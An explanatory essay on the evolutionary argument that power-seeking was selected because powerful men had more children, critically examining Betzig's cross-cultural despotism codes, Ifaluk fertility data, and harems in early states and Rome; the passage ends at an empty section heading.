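# Despotism, Reproductive Success and the Evolution of Human Power-Seeking

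## The argument from rulers' children to an evolved urge for power

In many societies powerful men have had more wives, concubines and children than other men, and a few rulers have had hundreds. Since the 1970s some anthropologists and biologists have taken this as a clue to why people want power. If power led to men having more children for long enough, they reason, then people alive today descend disproportionately from men who wanted power and used it, and may have inherited that desire. Other researchers, working from the same record, dispute nearly every part of this argument. According to a reverse form of the argument, an artificial intelligence would have no urge to abuse power because it has no ancestors.

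Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 until his death in 1834, is an extreme case. One chronicler recorded 157 of his wives, and other reports put the number between 300 and 1,000. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* (Saadat, 2024) relied on two nineteenth-century historians who credited him with 260 children, of whom 101 were alive when he died. It is unclear how the historians gathered their figures, and they may have used the same source. The 159 children who died before their father were 61 per cent of the total, close to the loss of about two in three that a European physician described for Iranian families of the period. If the numbers are roughly right, the shah had so many children because so many women bore them, and his children did not survive much better than other people's.

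Moulay Ismael, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is reputed to have had even more children. A French diplomat credited him with 600 sons by 1704, from four wives and 500 concubines. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, estimated the total, including daughters, at 1,171 children in 32 years. Their computer simulation reached that total with an average of 0.83 to 1.63 copulations a day, depending on the model of conception. The diplomat's number is therefore at least possible, though a simulation cannot confirm it.

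Men who rank far below rulers can also have a reproductive advantage. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (2011) studied the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, who live by foraging and small-scale gardening. It reports that men who were more likely to win a fight had more children within marriage for their age. Men with more influence in the community also had more children, and fewer of their children died.

### Selection, reproductive success and skew

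Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in a trait, children inherit the difference at least partly from their parents, and individuals with one version of the trait leave more offspring because of it. That version then becomes more common over generations. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and the trait need not make individuals happier or longer-lived.

Reproductive success is the number of a person's offspring, usually counted as those who survive to a given age. Some researchers count live births, while others count children who reach five or fifteen. The choice can matter a good deal, as with Fath-Ali Shah, whose reproductive success was 260 by one count and 101 by another.

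Reproductive skew is how unequally the members of one sex in a group share reproduction. A simple measure is the variance, which is the average squared difference between each person's number of children and the mean. Suppose ten men and ten women in a village have forty children together, four per woman. If each man has one wife, each man also has four children, and the variance is zero for both sexes.

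If one man instead marries four of the women, he has sixteen children. Six other men have one wife and four children each, and the remaining three have no wife and no children. The men still have forty children in total and four on average, because every child has one father, but the variance is now (12² + 3 × 4²) ÷ 10 = 19.2. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which one man marries all ten women.

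| Marriages | Women's average (variance) | Children per man | Men's average (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every man has one wife | 4 (0) | 4 each | 4 (0) |
| One man has four wives, six have one, three have none | 4 (0) | 16 for one, 4 each for six, 0 for three | 4 (19.2) |
| One man has ten wives, nine have none | 4 (0) | 40 for one, 0 for nine | 4 (144) |

The man with four wives has twelve extra children, but the three unmarried men have twelve fewer between them, so the average for men does not change. Published figures often show different averages for men and women, but Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009) explain in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* that such data do not come from a closed population, and some of the fathers or mothers are missing from the sample.

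Variance in reproductive success also doesn't show why some men had more children than others. If the man with four wives had won them in a lottery, his success would not depend on any trait his children could inherit, so there would be no selection. Brown and colleagues make the general point that selection requires unequal reproduction, but occurs on a trait only if success depends on having it.

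### Why men usually vary more than women

Pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, while a man's total depends much more on how many women bear children by him. The geneticist Angus Bateman tested this idea in fruit flies in 1948. He reported that males varied more than females in both number of offspring and number of mates, and that extra mates brought males more offspring but made little difference for females. He argued that this was because eggs take more resources to produce than sperm. In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers extended the reasoning to everything a parent invests in its young, including feeding and defence. The sex that invests less, usually the male, competes for access to the sex that invests more.

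The rule has exceptions, some of which the theory predicts. In species where fathers do most of the care for the young, females may compete harder for males than males do for females. Cooperative breeders, which raise their young with the help of other group members, generally mate monogamously, yet reproductive success varies very widely within both sexes. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, attribute this to breeding demands so heavy that only individuals with ample resources can reproduce effectively.

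Bateman's own evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. Borgerhoff Mulder (2024), in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*, recounts that Bateman and those who cited him emphasised the last two of his six series of experiments. When all six are combined, the claim that only males benefit from extra mates no longer holds. She still thinks that the basic logic holds up despite criticism, and that men's reproductive success typically varies more than women's.

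The difference between men and women in how much their reproductive success varies depends on the society. Brown and colleagues found that across 18 populations, the ratio of male to female variance ranged from 0.79 in Finnish genealogies to 4.75 among the Dogon of Mali. The ratios were higher under polygyny, in which one man has several wives or regular female partners at the same time. In the monogamous populations, the variance did not differ reliably between the sexes. Ross and colleagues compared 90 human societies with 49 other mammal species. They found that the sex difference in reproductive skew, or how unevenly reproduction is distributed, is smaller in humans than in most other mammals, though within the mammalian range. They add that most men in most polygynous societies have only one wife. Royal harems are therefore a poor guide to how much reproductive success ordinarily varies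 among men.

### Status, and two senses of "adaptive"

Most of the research concerns status, which is broader than political power. Status is relative access to contested resources in a group. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) counts the deference and admiration of other members among those resources. A person can gain status through dominance, where others give way because they fear violence or the loss of something the person controls, or through prestige, where others freely defer out of respect for the person's skill or knowledge and benefit from staying close. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* uses the definitions of Henrich and Gil-White, who argued that dominance is common among social species but prestige is unique to humans, who depend heavily on learning from one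 another.

Dominance and prestige are hard to separate in practice, because a strong man may both frighten his neighbours and protect them. Researchers also disagree about how far dominance works without prestige. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* describes both as effective routes to rank. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) reports that, in established groups around the world, harming others without also providing benefits does not reliably raise a person's status. This disagreement affects what selection could have favoured, since a man can rise through respect without wanting to coerce people.

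An adaptation is also easily confused with adaptive behaviour. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised its bearers' reproductive success in past generations. Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that raises reproductive success now, whether or not it evolved to do so. The human liking for sugar is probably an adaptation from a time when sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit, but it may well do harm where cheap sweets are plentiful. A man who fathers fifty children as a sperm donor is behaving adaptively, but nobody supposes that men evolved a desire to donate sperm. Keeping a harem was plainly adaptive behaviour for Fath-Ali Shah, but the number of his children cannot show whether an adaptation lay behind it, or which one.

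### The argument in four steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful men had more children than other men.
2. They did so widely enough, and for long enough, for selection to act.
3. Selection therefore built a motive to seek power and to exploit it.
4. A system without that history lacks the motive.

"Built" is shorthand for saying that people with a stronger inherited inclination towards power left more descendants, so the inclination spread until it became a normal part of human psychology.

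Step 1 requires comparing how many surviving children powerful men and other men in the same society had, with reasonable certainty about who the fathers were. Counts of wives or births are weaker evidence. Chronicles tend to supply only half of the comparison, because historians had reason to count a king's children but not his servants'. Power must also have caused the difference. Healthy men might both rise in rank and father more children, which would make rank and family size correlate even if neither affected the other.

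The second step concerns how long and how widely high status has brought men more children. Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, and agriculture began to spread about 10,000 years ago, which is some 400 generations at 25 years each. The evidence must therefore show either that status already brought men more children among foragers, or that selection since then has been strong enough to change human psychology. The evidence need not show unbroken dynasties. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that mutation and sexual recombination break up successful combinations of genes in each generation, so the descendants of particular high-status men may not keep their lead, but selection can still favour traits that help people gain status.

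The argument depends most on step 3. Few dispute that people strive for status. Smith (2016), in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, calls such attempts ubiquitous in human groups and particularly evident among men. The anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1979 that most societies count as success the things that make reproduction likely. But several motives could produce the same behavior. A ruler might fill a harem because he wants power for its own sake, because he wants sex and happens to have the means, because a large household earns him admiration, or because he has learned that kings do this. Evidence for step 3 has to distinguish between these motives, which a correlation between rank and number of children cannot do. Borgerhoff Mulder describes much of the early work in human sociobiology as correlational, with little attention to how the traits in question develop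 or pass from one generation to the next.

Step 3 also combines an urge to seek power with an urge to abuse it, and each needs separate support. The urge to abuse power is a motive, triggered by having power, to use it for oneself and one's kin at others' expense, so evidence for it must come from what people do once they have power. The record of rulers' children covers male rulers, so it gives no direct evidence about whether women share either urge.

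Step 4 is an inference from the absence of a cause to the absence of its effect. That inference is good only if nothing else can produce the effect. Birds can fly because of natural selection, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Even a complete proof that selection gave humans the urge for power would leave open whether some other process could produce it.

The steps can fail separately. Kings may have had huge families, as step 1 requires, but too recently for step 2. High status may have led to more children since the Pleistocene, but the resulting adaptation may have been a wish for respect that had nothing to do with exploitation. Step 3 could hold even if the claims about harems are doubtful, because selection could have worked through modest advantages in small groups that never had a king. Step 4 depends on step 3 in a less obvious way, because if people acquire the urge to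 abuse power by some route other than selection, the lack of an evolutionary past does not show that the urge is absent.

In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, the anthropologist Laura Betzig draws on accounts of how over a hundred societies resolved conflicts to argue that men have used power to reproduce, above all under despotism. By despotism she means rule in which the powerful settle conflicts in their own favour and harm subjects with impunity. Others accept that rulers kept harems but argue that despotism is recent and depends on particular institutions, and so reveals little about human nature. Other critics object that having many children does not prove an adaptation. Researchers who measure status and fertility in small societies ask whether the reproductive advantage was ever large enough to shape the mind, and geneticists search the Y chromosomes of living men for signs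 of descent from prolific rulers. Some who accept an evolved motive for status deny that it is a motive to abuse power. Others would accept the first three steps of the argument but reject the fourth.

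## Betzig's case that men use power to reproduce

Betzig's argument starts from conflicts of interest, such as two men wanting the same land, the same fish or the same woman. A sufficiently powerful man can settle the conflict in his own favour and punish anyone who objects. Betzig argued that men in this position have generally taken more than an equal share and used it to have children. They took women to bear the children, and food and labour to raise them.

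A despot can use power to reproduce without thinking about his descendants, as long as he wants women and wants his sons to live well. A Darwinian would expect men everywhere to have these motives. Most men can't act on them fully because other men stop them, but a despot can, so his behaviour is unusually informative about what men want.

### Where the idea came from

Betzig (1992), in *A Little History of Darwinian History*, traces her field to a change in biology in the 1960s and 1970s. Biologists had disagreed about whether selection works mainly on groups, individuals or genes, and George Williams argued in 1966 that it is most effective among individuals. That made it hard to see why one individual would help another. William Hamilton had proposed in 1964 that helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper, and Robert Trivers added in 1971 that the recipient may return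 the help.

The biologist Richard Alexander applied these ideas to people. He inspired the anthropologists Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons, who in 1979 published the first collection of studies that tested the ideas on human behaviour. One chapter examined which side people took in an axe fight in a tribal village, another how men in Persia acquired wealth, and a third why high castes in India killed newborn girls.

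Mildred Dickemann wrote the chapter on infanticide and two more papers on very unequal societies, including ancient China, medieval Europe and the Middle East. Many of these societies practised hypergyny, in which women marry men of higher rank. A family gains grandchildren with better prospects if a daughter marries upwards, so families offer dowries to compete for the few men at the top. Families already at the top have nobody above them for their daughters to marry, and Dickemann argued that this made daughters less valuable to them than sons. She also attributed footbinding and the seclusion of women to reproductive competition. Betzig calls her the "mother" of Darwinian history and credits these papers, more than any others, with the research that followed.

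John Hartung argued in 1982 that many societies leave wealth to sons because, where men can have several wives, wealth brings a family more grandchildren through a son than through a daughter. He predicted that inheritance would favour sons most strongly in polygynous societies, and his comparison of societies supported this. Douglas White and Michael Burton (1988), in *Causes of Polygyny*, group Hartung and Chagnon with other sociobiologists who see polygyny as a strategy of having many children and investing little in each. Dickemann and Hartung had dealt with marriage and property, and Betzig added political power, particularly the power to hurt people.

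### Coding despotism in 104 societies

In her 1982 paper and the 1986 book that extended it, Betzig looked for a connection between hierarchy, bias in how conflicts end, and degree of polygyny. If her theory is right, men at the top of steep hierarchies should win more of their conflicts, and men who win more should have larger harems. She used harem size to measure a man's reproductive success.

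The societies for which Betzig published codes belong to the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that George Murdock and Douglas White drew up in 1969. They chose societies from different parts of the world, so that neighbours with the same customs would not fill the list, and tied each one to a particular place and date. Researchers read what ethnographers, missionaries and travellers wrote about each society and turn the accounts into numerical codes. Anyone can then check whether two sets of codes are correlated.

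D-PLACE's *Despotic Bias in Conflict Resolution*, an entry in an online database of cultures, reproduces Betzig's code for despotism. She counted a society as despotic if one person could commit a major offence such as murder without being punished or even accused, while another might suffer severely or die for something as trivial as an insult, or for no reason at all. She counted despotism as absent if bias was "not extreme" and usually came from differences in strength, kinship connections or wealth. Despotism was present in 14 societies and absent in 90.

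The 90 societies were not necessarily fair. Betzig would still have coded despotism as absent in a society where a man with six brothers might regularly win disputes with a man who had none. The code separates the most extreme societies from the rest, so it cannot show whether moderate differences in power had a moderate effect on reproduction.

The measure of despotism also leaves out how a ruler treats his slaves and household. This helps the test by keeping polygyny out of the measure. A ruler's wives and concubines belong to his household, so a coder cannot call a society despotic merely because the ruler keeps a hundred women captive. Hierarchy and despotism are harder to separate. Betzig defines a despot as someone at the head of the social hierarchy, so a society without a hierarchy could hardly qualify as despotic, and some correlation between the two follows from the definition.

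Betzig found that the three variables were correlated. Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, cite this worldwide comparison as evidence for Irons's idea that people who succeed by the standards of their culture also have more children. But the contrast between despotic societies and others depends on only 14 cases, and the group would shrink by a seventh if a second reader disagreed about two of them.

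This matters more because Betzig both proposed the hypothesis and coded the accounts. A coder who knows what result to expect may unintentionally interpret doubtful passages in its favour. Researchers usually guard against this by asking people who do not know the hypothesis to code the same accounts. Betzig did make it possible for others to check her work by publishing her codes for despotism and for harems in the journal *World Cultures* in 1990.

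The number of a man's wives is also an imperfect measure of how many children he has. Some wives and some husbands are infertile, and a man with hundreds of women may rarely sleep with most of them. The largest harems need not occur where polygyny is most common. White and Burton report that earlier comparisons found polygyny to be most frequent in societies of intermediate complexity. This is compatible with Betzig's result, because a king can have hundreds of wives in a country where nearly every other man has one. But her correlation covers only the men at the top, so it cannot show how much reproduction varied among everyone else.

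Another difficulty is that societies may resemble each other because they have common ancestors or have borrowed each other's customs. Suppose a style of kingship with arbitrary executions and a large harem spreads from one kingdom to two neighbours. A researcher who counts these as three cases of despotism occurring with polygyny has only one independent case. Murdock and White spaced out their societies to reduce this problem, but even distant societies can share some history. Researchers can now use language family trees to allow for common descent, but this is difficult to do well with so few societies from each language family in the sample.

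### Why subjects stay

Betzig's codes record how conflicts ended, but they do not explain why people put up with the outcome. Her own explanation is that subjects tolerate exploitation when they have nowhere better to go. *Correlates of conflict resolution across cultures*, which compared who resolves conflicts and what they gain or lose by it, noted as late as 2021 that systematic evidence about these people had been unavailable for a representative sample of societies.

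If a farmer harvests 100 baskets of grain under a chief and could have 60 elsewhere, after subtracting what he would lose by moving, he is better off staying as long as the chief takes fewer than 40. If deserts and hostile neighbours reduce the 60 to 20, the chief can take almost 80 and the farmer will still be better off staying. Models of reproductive skew apply similar reasoning to animals that must choose between breeding little in a group and trying to breed elsewhere.

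Betzig draws here on the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who argued in 1970 that early states in Mesopotamia, Egypt and Peru arose on fertile land surrounded by deserts or mountains. She extends the idea to the decline of despotism, which she attributes largely to the settlement of the Americas. Europeans who disliked their rulers could leave for what she calls two empty continents. People already lived there, but her argument requires only that migrants could take land.

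Betzig had also seen chiefs work less and receive more than other islanders on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll. In a 2004 comment, summarised by Peaceful Societies, a website about communities with little violence, she asked why the islanders accepted this. The nearest land was another tiny atoll 30 miles away across open sea, and she concluded that "better fighters do best where worse fighters are trapped."

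How hard it is for subjects to leave limits how much a ruler can safely take, but he may not take that much or use it to have children. Other things also affect how subjects fare. Ifaluk stayed just as far from other islands during the twentieth century, yet its chiefs lost many of their privileges as missionaries and colonial governments weakened their authority. An outside power that can overrule a chief may protect subjects who cannot leave him.

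### Children, rank and salaries on Ifaluk

Ifaluk, in the western Caroline Islands, covers about half a square mile and had 446 inhabitants when Paul Turke and Betzig worked there in 1983. They recorded the children of every living man aged 16 or older. Their data therefore included counts of children for both high-ranking men and other men in the same place, which the comparison of societies lacked.

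Seven men exercised the authority of chiefs. A chief's heir is normally his oldest sister's oldest son, and informants named ten men who might succeed the current chiefs. Two other men advised the highest-ranking chiefs. The island also had a newer elite, mostly schoolteachers, whom the American administration paid one to three dollars an hour. An ordinary household earned only 10 to 30 dollars a month by selling copra (dried coconut).

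Turke and Betzig estimated men's lifetime fertility from the ages at which they had fathered children. For each five-year period between 16 and 50, they divided the number of children born to men in that age range by the number of men who had reached it. The sum of the seven results is the number of children a man would father if he lived through all seven periods and had children at his group's average rate in each.

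| Group of men | Estimated lifetime number of children |
|---|---|
| Current and former salaried employees | 7.99 |
| Possible successors to chiefs | 6.57 |
| Chiefs, possible successors and advisors together | 5.63 |
| All men | 5.35 |
| Men with neither rank nor salary | 4.05 |
| Chiefs alone | 3.30 |

Men with salaries had about twice as many children as men with neither rank nor salary. Chiefs, successors and advisors as a group also had more, and the difference remained when Turke and Betzig allowed for the men's years of birth. But the chiefs themselves had fewer children than any other group in the table.

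Turke and Betzig suspected that some of the chiefs were sterile. One had no children despite three successive marriages totaling more than forty years. Two others fathered one child each when young and none later. Venereal disease may have reduced fertility in the region before antibiotics were available. Without the suspected men, the chiefs average 6.0 children, more than the island average.

This explanation is plausible, but the correction favours the chiefs because it removes the infertile chiefs and compares the rest with a population that still includes infertile men. Among men over 50 with neither rank nor salary, six out of fourteen had no children, and leaving them out would have raised the commoners' average too. With only seven chiefs, one or two men can change the result in either direction.

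The study is stronger on cause and effect. A large family could not have made a man a chief, because the position passes by descent. Nearly all the employees got their jobs before they started having children or soon afterwards. Their children did not make them rich either, since Turke observed that islanders under 20 did very little productive work. Turke and Betzig assumed that every husband was the father of his wife's children, which they thought was nearly true. Only ten of the births were outside marriage, and for those they relied on the attending health worker to identify the father.

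Turke and Betzig had expected rich and high-ranking men to marry early and to choose especially fertile wives. The salaried men fitted this prediction fairly well. Their wives had their first children younger than other women did, and had later children closer together. Better food may have helped, because it can make mothers more fertile and allow them to wean babies sooner. But men of chiefly rank started late. Their partners were about 26 on average at their first birth, compared with 22 for the partners of ordinary men, and Turke and Betzig could not explain the delay.

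By 1983 Christian influence and colonial rule had also reduced the chiefs' privileges, including polygyny, which islanders remembered as once common among chiefs. Turke and Betzig therefore predicted that money would have a stronger effect than rank, and the results supported their prediction. But because the most successful fathers on Ifaluk were men with steady government pay, the study supports Irons's general idea about cultural success much more clearly than it supports the claim that men use coercive power to have more children.

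Turke and Betzig nevertheless drew a broad conclusion about human nature. They reasoned that culture could evolve only if the behaviour it made possible was adaptive at the time, and that the psychological mechanisms that kept behaviour adaptive then may have continued to do so since. They conceded that culture might drift away from what selection favours, either because selection is too slow to correct it or because ideas can spread whether or not they help people reproduce. But only Darwinian theory, they argued, predicts that people still strive to leave more descendants, and the fertility of successful men on Ifaluk fits that prediction.

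A weaker assumption would explain the same numbers. If men want money and marriage, and money buys food and medical care, rich men will have more children whether or not they are trying to have more descendants. Harrington (1987), in *Power Begets*, had a similar doubt about Betzig's book, or at least about its label. He praised the book as interesting and scholarly but called its hypothesis "allegedly Darwinian". The anthropologist Donald Symons developed a fuller objection, that counting children is the wrong way to identify an adaptation. Betzig later wrote that people often, but not always, respond adaptively to their circumstances, and that some puzzles remain.

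### What the chiefs took, and how they kept it

Betzig also wrote a history of the island, *A Not So Perfect Peace* (1991), with Santus Wichimai, whose father was one of their informants. It reports that chiefs of the leading clans still received almost twice as many fish as other men when the islanders divided a communal catch. One chief also received tribute in fish, palm wine and breadfruit twice a year, though he might share it with his clan. In the past, only the highest clan could claim turtles and giant groper, which might provide hundreds of pounds of meat. Chiefs had a right to several wives, and an eighteenth-century missionary, Cantova, thought that some in the region had as many as nine.

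Chiefs could also do less physical work, and Betzig found that they rested almost twice as much as other men their age. They and their wives spent more time with their children than other parents did, and other islanders gave the chiefs' children more attention too. Rank on Ifaluk therefore seems to have brought more help in raising each child, which differs from the pattern of many children and little care for each that White and Burton associate with sociobiological accounts of polygyny.

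Kinship partly explains who received food. In *Food Sharing on Ifaluk*, Betzig and Turke (1986) tested Hamilton's theory that selection favours a gift when k > 1/r. Here k is the recipient's reproductive benefit divided by the giver's reproductive loss, and r is the proportion of genes they share by descent. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Islanders shared food with close relatives, and gave more readily to households with many dependent children. But they also considered what they might lose by not giving to people of rank.

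Defying the chiefs was reputedly dangerous. Islanders told Betzig and Wichimai that early in the twentieth century the chiefs paid a sorcerer to wipe out a household of around seventy people. Its young men had repeatedly taken fish from communal catches and shared them equally among all the households except those of the chiefs. The sorcerer is supposed to have finished by about 1940. Disease is a much more likely cause of so many deaths over several decades, so the story is better evidence of what people feared than of what the chiefs did.

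Betzig and Wichimai use punishment as a clue to who benefited from an exchange, since the side that gains more should be the one forcing the other to take part. They first consider the tribute that Ifaluk's people carried to Yap, a larger island some 300 miles away. Earlier scholars thought that Ifaluk and the other outer islands gained more than Yap did. Betzig and Wichimai reply that nobody has suggested the outer islanders forced Yap to take part, and that any threats came from Yap. On Ifaluk itself, the chiefs made the threats and received food and women.

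The inference is weaker than it looks, because a group may punish people who break an arrangement that benefits everyone. Each fisherman does better if he skips the work and still eats the fish, but if they all do so there are no fish. The anthropologist Richard Sosis interprets fish sharing on Ifaluk this way. According to Peaceful Societies, he found that shares follow the amount of land people own and that the fishermen do not control the division. The distributors may give no fish to people who repeatedly don't take part. One man who avoided communal work had to cover his house with a plastic sheet because too few neighbours came to mend the roof.

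Sosis and Betzig could both be partly right. Betzig and Wichimai accept that chiefs helped commoners by organising fishing and public building, settling disputes and discouraging theft. They argue that chiefs gained most from this order because they worked less and received more. If chiefs' families controlled more land, a rule that divides fish by land would be enough to give them larger shares. To judge how far chiefs exploited commoners, a researcher would need to know what commoners could have caught and kept without chiefs.

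High-ranking men on Ifaluk were also sometimes punished. When the future head of one leading clan hid a fish from a communal catch, the chiefs had his crops cut down. About a century before Betzig and Wichimai wrote, the island's highest chief took a lover from his own clan, which counted as incest. His clan decided that he must die, and a nephew who might succeed him killed him with a fishing spear. This is the only remembered verdict against a chief, but it does not fit Betzig's code, in which despots are completely immune from punishment. The legends of Ifaluk's wars also caused her and Wichimai some difficulty, because she had argued that men commonly fight over women. In every legend, the victors killed the women along with everyone else and settled the land with their own people.

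Ifaluk also shows how much a code can depend on which account the coder reads. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who visited in the late 1940s, wrote that he had never seen a chief abuse his power by demanding property, gifts or women. The most violent act another ethnographer saw in a year was a shove. Betzig and her colleagues saw no violence between adults in six months. But the missionary Cantova, who wrote in 1722 after eight months with castaways from a nearby atoll, described subjects who lay face down before their chiefs and obeyed them blindly. Betzig and Wichimai argue that foreign guns and missionaries had pacified the islands by the time anthropologists arrived. If they are right, later observers may have missed despotism in many other places too. However, the earlier evidence consists of Cantova's second-hand report and stories that islanders told generations afterwards, which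 could just as easily exaggerate the despotism.

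## Harems, concubines and children in early states

In 1983 Ifaluk had only seven chiefs, and they had lost much of their power. The kings of early states commanded armies and collected taxes, so if men use power to reproduce, the effect should be easiest to see among them. Betzig studied these kings in a 1993 chapter on "the first six civilizations", Mesopotamia, Egypt, India, China, Mexico and Peru. Summers, in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* (2005), describes her result as a reproductive hierarchy parallel to the political one. Emperors had access to thousands of women and noblemen to hundreds, and at the bottom were large numbers of poor, outcast men.

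The historian Walter Scheidel discussed many of the same topics in "Sex and Empire", his chapter in Morris and Scheidel's *The Dynamics of Ancient Empires* (2009). He argues that conquest gave men more children by letting them capture women and seize land and goods that they could use to support or buy more women. Scheidel accepts as evidence any behaviour that would ordinarily lead to more children, even if nobody counted the children. Most of his material is therefore about women, whose numbers in a king's harem ancient writers often recorded. They recorded the number of his children much less often.

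### Women by rank

The clearest report of women allotted by rank comes from Peru, where in 1613 the chronicler Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala listed how many women the Inca state had allowed men of each rank.

| Rank | Women allowed |
|---|---|
| Principal nobles | 50 |
| Leaders of vassal nations | 30 |
| Provincial governors | 20 |
| Lower chiefs, depending on their number of subordinates | 3 to 15 |

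The Inca state took girls from their homes at the age of eight to ten and sorted them by birth, looks and aptitude. Girls related to the ruler by blood served the cult of the Sun and had to remain chaste. The ruler chose secondary wives from the most beautiful of the others, gave some girls to chiefs he wished to reward, and left the rest to work as servants. Scheidel sees this as a ruler sharing women with the men he needed to run the empire.

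Guaman Poma wrote about eighty years after the Spanish conquest, and his round numbers are how many women a man of each rank was entitled to. A governor entitled to twenty may have had only six. Guaman Poma also doesn't list how many children men of any rank had.

A similar doubt applies to China under the Western Zhou dynasty, where the king supposedly had one queen, three consorts, nine wives of the second rank, twenty-seven of the third and eighty-one concubines. Each number is three times the one before, which suggests an ideal court more than a real one. But the arrangement did serve a sexual purpose, since court ladies recorded the women's menstrual cycles and scheduled their nights with the king accordingly. Other totals look just as artificial. According to one tradition, the king of Asante, in West Africa, had 3,333 wives, a number Scheidel takes to be symbolic. According to another,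 the Persian king Darius III had 360 concubines, nearly one for each day of the year.

The largest figures Scheidel reports come from India, where sources describe royal harems of up to 16,000 women. The Persian king Khusrau II supposedly had either 3,000 concubines or 12,000 women, and the Han emperors of China supposedly had 6,000 women in the second century CE. An emperor who slept with a different woman every night would need more than sixteen years to sleep with all 6,000, so even if the Han figure is accurate, most of the women would have had little chance of bearing his child.

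### Who lived in a harem

Palace archives are better evidence than chronicles, because clerks had less reason to impress anyone. At Mari, a kingdom on the Euphrates in the eighteenth century BCE, the number of palace women rose from 44 under one king to 232 under his successor Zimri-Lim, partly because Zimri-Lim had brought back captives from a city he conquered. But not all 232 were his sexual partners. In one letter he asked his queen to choose thirty or so weavers for him who were attractive and had no blemish from their toenails to their hair. He then wrote again to say he would choose the girls himself. These women were to weave and also to be sexually available to the king, so a count of palace women cannot show how many he slept with.

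Kings also held women for political reasons. The pharaoh Amenhotep II brought 323 daughters and 232 sons of princes back to Egypt from Palestine, along with 270 female singers. Since he took sons too, at least some of the daughters were probably hostages for their fathers' good behaviour. When a princess from Mitanni, in northern Syria, married Amenhotep III, she arrived with 317 ladies-in-waiting. A retinue that large displayed the rank of both courts, regardless of what the pharaoh did with the women afterwards.

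Greek authors had reason to exaggerate when they wrote that Persian kings had hundreds of concubines, because they liked to portray these kings as idle and debauched. Scheidel defends the outline of their stories because local records agree with it. A Babylonian chronicle reports that after Artaxerxes III sacked Sidon in the 340s BCE, captive women from the city entered his palace. The chronicle confirms that Persian kings took women in war, but not that they had as many concubines as the Greeks claimed.

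Scheidel also argues that harems grew and shrank with empires. The Khmer kings of Cambodia supposedly had 3,000 to 5,000 concubines at the height of their power and 200 to 300 after it declined. In the Bible, King David has eight named wives and some others, his son Solomon has 700 wives and 300 concubines, and Solomon's son Rehoboam, who ruled a much smaller kingdom, has 18 wives and 60 concubines. Scheidel says the historical accuracy of the biblical numbers is of secondary importance because they follow the same pattern as other Near Eastern records. That is reasonable for studying what people expected of a powerful king. But a writer who shared the expectation might have made up a large harem to fit a great king, in which case the correlation would reflect storytelling rather than actual harem sizes.

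Private contracts avoid this problem because nobody wrote them to glorify a king. In Old Babylonian marriage contracts, no husband has more than two women. A few centuries before the Persian conquest and for some time after it, Babylonian owners hired out slave women as concubines for eighteen litres of barley a day. An adult worker earned six litres a day, so ordinary men could not afford this for long. The contracts support the claim that wealth determined how many women a man could have, though the numbers were far smaller than in the royal harems.

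It is harder to tell how many men went without wives as a result. A Franciscan in Mexico, who already had a low opinion of Aztec marriage customs, complained that the lords had taken so many women that an ordinary man could scarcely find one to marry. In sixth-century Iran, the reformer Mazdak won a large following by preaching that men with more than their share of land, goods or women had no better right to the surplus than anyone else. King Khusrau I put the movement down with much bloodshed. The surviving accounts of Mazdak are confused, but they suggest that poorer men resented the nobles' harems.

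### Rome: one wife and many slaves

Roman law allowed a man only one wife at a time. In two 1992 papers, "Roman Polygyny" and "Roman Monogamy", Betzig distinguished the women Roman men married from the women with whom they had children. A rich man had legal heirs by his wife and could have other children by his slaves.

A slave woman's child was a slave and belonged to her owner, even if he was the father. He could free the child, adopt it, leave it property or sell it. Scheidel calls the gain to the father "marginal reproductive success", meaning extra children who have no claim on the estate. A man with three sons by his wife and ten by slaves could still divide his land among only his wife's sons. Scheidel finds the same arrangement in polygynous states, where the children of concubines often inherited little or nothing. Among the Inca, for example, most of the ruler's children by concubines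 took their mothers' status.

Roman law provides the best evidence that owners had children with their slaves. A married man who slept with his own slave did not commit adultery. A slave normally had to be at least thirty to be freed, but the law made an exception for an owner's natural child. The jurist Ulpian considered what happens when a man inherits an estate whose slaves include his father, mother or brothers. Jurists sometimes invented such cases, but some inscriptions also name one man as both the owner and the father of a slave.

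Roman writers also describe masters sleeping with their slaves. The poet Martial joked that Quirinalis wanted sons but no wife, so he filled his town house and country estates with his children by slave girls. In the first century CE, the philosopher Musonius Rufus criticised men who slept with their slaves and complained that some people saw nothing wrong in it. Martial, as a satirist, and Musonius, as a moralist, both had reason to exaggerate how common the practice was, but neither would have had an audience if it were unknown.

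Betzig proposed that Romans kept slave women in order to breed children by them, and that owners freed so many slaves because the slaves were often their relatives. Scheidel thinks her suggestion about kinship improves on earlier explanations, which ignored it. But he sees no way to show that men bought women for breeding, and he reverses her claim, arguing that "certain women bred their masters' bastards because they were slaves." In his version, children result from an owner's power over women who cannot refuse him, whether or not he planned to have any.

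The number of these children is unknown. Scheidel compares Rome with the American South, where, by one estimate, white men had fathered 4 to 8 per cent of slaves in the 1850s. Roman owners faced less disapproval and may have fathered a larger share. Still, the American figure shows that owners could routinely exploit slave women while the great majority of slave children had slave fathers. The historian Ronald Syme noticed that Roman writers rarely mention aristocrats' illegitimate children, and attributed this to a code of silence. Scheidel agrees and takes the silence as a sign that the elite kept such children well apart from their heirs. But Roman writers would have been equally silent if aristocrats had few illegitimate children.

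Stories about emperors are weaker evidence still. Biographers claimed that Commodus had 300 concubines, but they generally told the worst sexual stories about the emperors they liked least. They also claimed that Augustus kept a passion for deflowering girls well into old age and that his wife helped find them, but he had only one acknowledged child, his daughter Julia.

### Moulay Ismael's children

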